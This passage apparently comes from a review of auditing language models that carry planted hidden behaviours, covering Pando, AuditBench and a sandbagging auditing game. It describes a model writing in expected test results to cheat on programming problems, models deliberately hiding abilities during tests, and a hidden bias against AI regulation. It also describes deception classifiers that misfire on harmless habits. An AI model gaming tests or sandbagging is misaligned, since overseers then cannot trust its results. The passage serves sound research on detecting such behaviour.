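The success rates also depend on how the researchers planted the trait. Wang and colleagues used a different training method to retrain 80 of the *Pando* models to follow the same rules. They then applied the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. Its results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted traits carry over to traits that arise naturally.

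Auditors rarely had to single out a component to find a planted behaviour. In one *AuditBench* case, the agent saw SAE latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy. Any of several related latents could have given the same hint, even if they had all shared a label. The agent found the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, though two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16. Cywiński and colleagues likewise gave their auditor lists of tokens or latent descriptions, sometimes up to 200. In *Pando*, the auditor had to work out which facts in the input mattered, not which part of the network used them.

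Even with a relevant latent, the agent could miss the behavior. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The SAE revealed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so a vague hint was worth following up. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three with harmless habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. Using transcripts, prompts and classifiers meant to detect deception in the activations, it judged only one of the five correctly and flagged all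 three innocent models. When it was also allowed to train the models, it judged two correctly.

The classifiers detected deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as using double negatives. The direction they had learned was a useful clue. However, "active when the model is deceptive" was also true of such habits, and the second team could not tell from the activations alone whether it was seeing deception or a harmless habit.
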